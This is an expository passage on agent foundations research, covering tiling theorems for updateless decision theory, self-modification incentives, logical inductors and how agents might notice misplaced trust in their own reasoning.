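In the comments on *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski explains why he lost interest in the proof-based approach. Proving that every action is safe seems to him worse than letting agents maximise expected value and proving things about the system as a whole. He says an agent trusts its later self if it wouldn't prefer to modify that self when given the chance, a definition that doesn't refer to soundness.

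Many agents that maximise expected utility fail this test. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, committing to pay has an expected value of $45. After heads, paying only loses the agent $10, so an ordinary agent refuses. If it could, such an agent would rewrite itself before the toss so that it would pay on heads.

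Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, removes this reason for rewriting. A UDT agent always does what it would have wanted to commit to in advance, judging by its original probabilities, so it pays the $10.

Demski, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport prove tiling theorems for two versions of UDT. In one version, the agent chooses its whole policy, a response to every possible observation, in a single calculation. The theorem for this version assumes that the world is fair, meaning that the agent's payoff depends only on its outward behaviour. For any policy that involves self-modification, another policy then produces the same behaviour without it and gets the same payoff, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. But no realistic agent could work out its whole policy in advance, and an agent that did would make no later decisions that it needed to trust.

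The other version chooses one action at a time. When the agent observes o, it picks the action a that maximises

E(u | π(o) = a)

where u is utility, π is the agent's policy, and E is the expectation under its original probabilities. This agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it has to press a red or a green button twice, with its memory of the first press erased in between. It earns $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times, and otherwise nothing. If it expects to press red on the other occasion, red is the better choice now. It would then gain by rewriting itself to press green.

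The theorem for this version therefore needs stronger assumptions:

- Limited self-modification. A self-modifying action changes the agent's response to exactly one other observation and can't force further modifications.
- Fine-grained fairness. Modifying that response is worth exactly as much as pretending to modify it, given that the agent would respond in the new way anyway.
- Faith in joint argmax. The agent considers the best pair of actions, one for now and one for the other observation. It expects at least as much from "my other action will be whichever one belongs to the best pair" as from naming that action.
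- Action coordination. The agent is certain that the other action that is best by itself also belongs to the best pair.
- Knowledge of the decision procedure. The agent is certain that it will choose by the UDT rule.

The proof starts with an arbitrary self-modifying action. Fairness implies that this action is worth as much as pretending to self-modify while making the other choice in the new way. That can't be worth more than the best pair of actions. Faith in joint argmax means that the agent expects to lose nothing by leaving the other choice to a calculation of the best pair. Action coordination means that its usual rule would produce the same choice, and the agent knows that it will follow that rule. So some action that leaves the agent unmodified is at least as good as the modification.

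The agent has to know, or overestimate, what its other choice is worth, but it doesn't need to know what that choice will be. Demski compares this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. A logically omniscient agent could satisfy the assumption easily. A limited agent might calculate that pressing green later is worth $10, but expect only $6 from "whatever I calculate to be best later". It would then have a reason to commit now to pressing green later.

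### Without omniscience

Demski wants to replace the omniscient agent with one based on a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and that no polynomial-time betting strategy can exploit without limit. He mentions a limited tiling result for such agents. But UDT relies on the agent's original probabilities, and a logical inductor's first probabilities can be almost anything because it has done so little computation. He conjectures that some extra conditions might solve this problem, but has no theorem yet.

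Demski's 2025 follow-up, *Communication & Trust*, relaxes a different assumption, that self-modifying actions are a separate class whose effects are certain. In the new version, the agent assigns every action some chance of disrupting the agent's own computation.

An unsigned manuscript, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, tries to remove omniscience from the theorem with the five assumptions. It lets the assumption of faith in joint argmax fail by an amount ε. The proof uses that assumption only once, so the error doesn't grow, and no self-modification can look better than the alternatives by more than ε.

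The manuscript then considers an agent that faces the same decisions repeatedly. The agent tests predictions about how much each pair of actions will earn, and stops relying on those that fail. Its errors and its preference for modifying itself both tend to 0 when averaged over all rounds so far. The same argument applies to errors about action coordination and the decision procedure.

This needs further assumptions. In one version, what the agent does in one situation must give no information about what it does in another, and one action must be best whatever the agent does elsewhere. Another version drops these conditions but requires the agent to try every pair of actions infinitely often, though more and more rarely. Both versions still require fairness and limited self-modification. Under fairness, the agent can learn what an irreversible modification is worth without carrying it out,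 by pretending to modify itself and then choosing as the modified agent would.

Trying everything would be a bad policy for the agent that runs the power grid, since some pairs of actions overload the grid. The guarantee about averages also has no deadline and doesn't cover any particular round. Errors can continue forever as long as they become rare enough, and one bad modification might cause a disaster. The manuscript replaces unlimited knowledge with an unlimited number of rounds, which a reasoner with limited resources doesn't have either.

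### Noticing misplaced trust

Weaver's rule is safe if T's axioms are true, and his theorem gives a partial test of whether they are. If T■ ever proves ■(0=1), T has a false axiom, even if T is consistent. The agent's own rule would then permit it to do anything, but its designers could make it stop instead. The test detects the false axiom when T is PA plus the axiom that PA is inconsistent, but not when T is PA plus the axiom that the set theory ZF is inconsistent. In the second case, if ZF is consistent, T■ never proves 0=1 with any number of ■s in front.

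*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* proposes that agents test their belief in soundness against experience and revise it when it fails. A chess program could learn that its rules are incomplete when its opponent castles. This works when a single observation can show that a theorem is false. But an agent that wrongly believes ZF is inconsistent believes only that a contradiction exists somewhere, and failing to find one doesn't refute that belief, however long the agent searches.

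In Ahrenbach's logics, no evidence can count against the claim that whatever the agent knows is true. If φ turns out to be false, the agent never knew φ and only believed it. The agent may well discover that a particular belief was wrong, but the logics have no rules for changing beliefs, so they don't specify which other beliefs it should give up.

Demski's theorems hold no matter how inaccurate the agent's expectations are. Faith in joint argmax allows the agent to overestimate how good its later choices will be, and an agent that does so has even less reason to change them. An agent that learns from repeated decisions could correct its expectations after poor results. But an updateless agent judges every response by its original probabilities, so it reacts to poor results only as far as is best under those probabilities. It also measures results by its own utility function. If pursuing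 that function harms people, the agent could still do exactly as well as it expected and find no reason to distrust itself.
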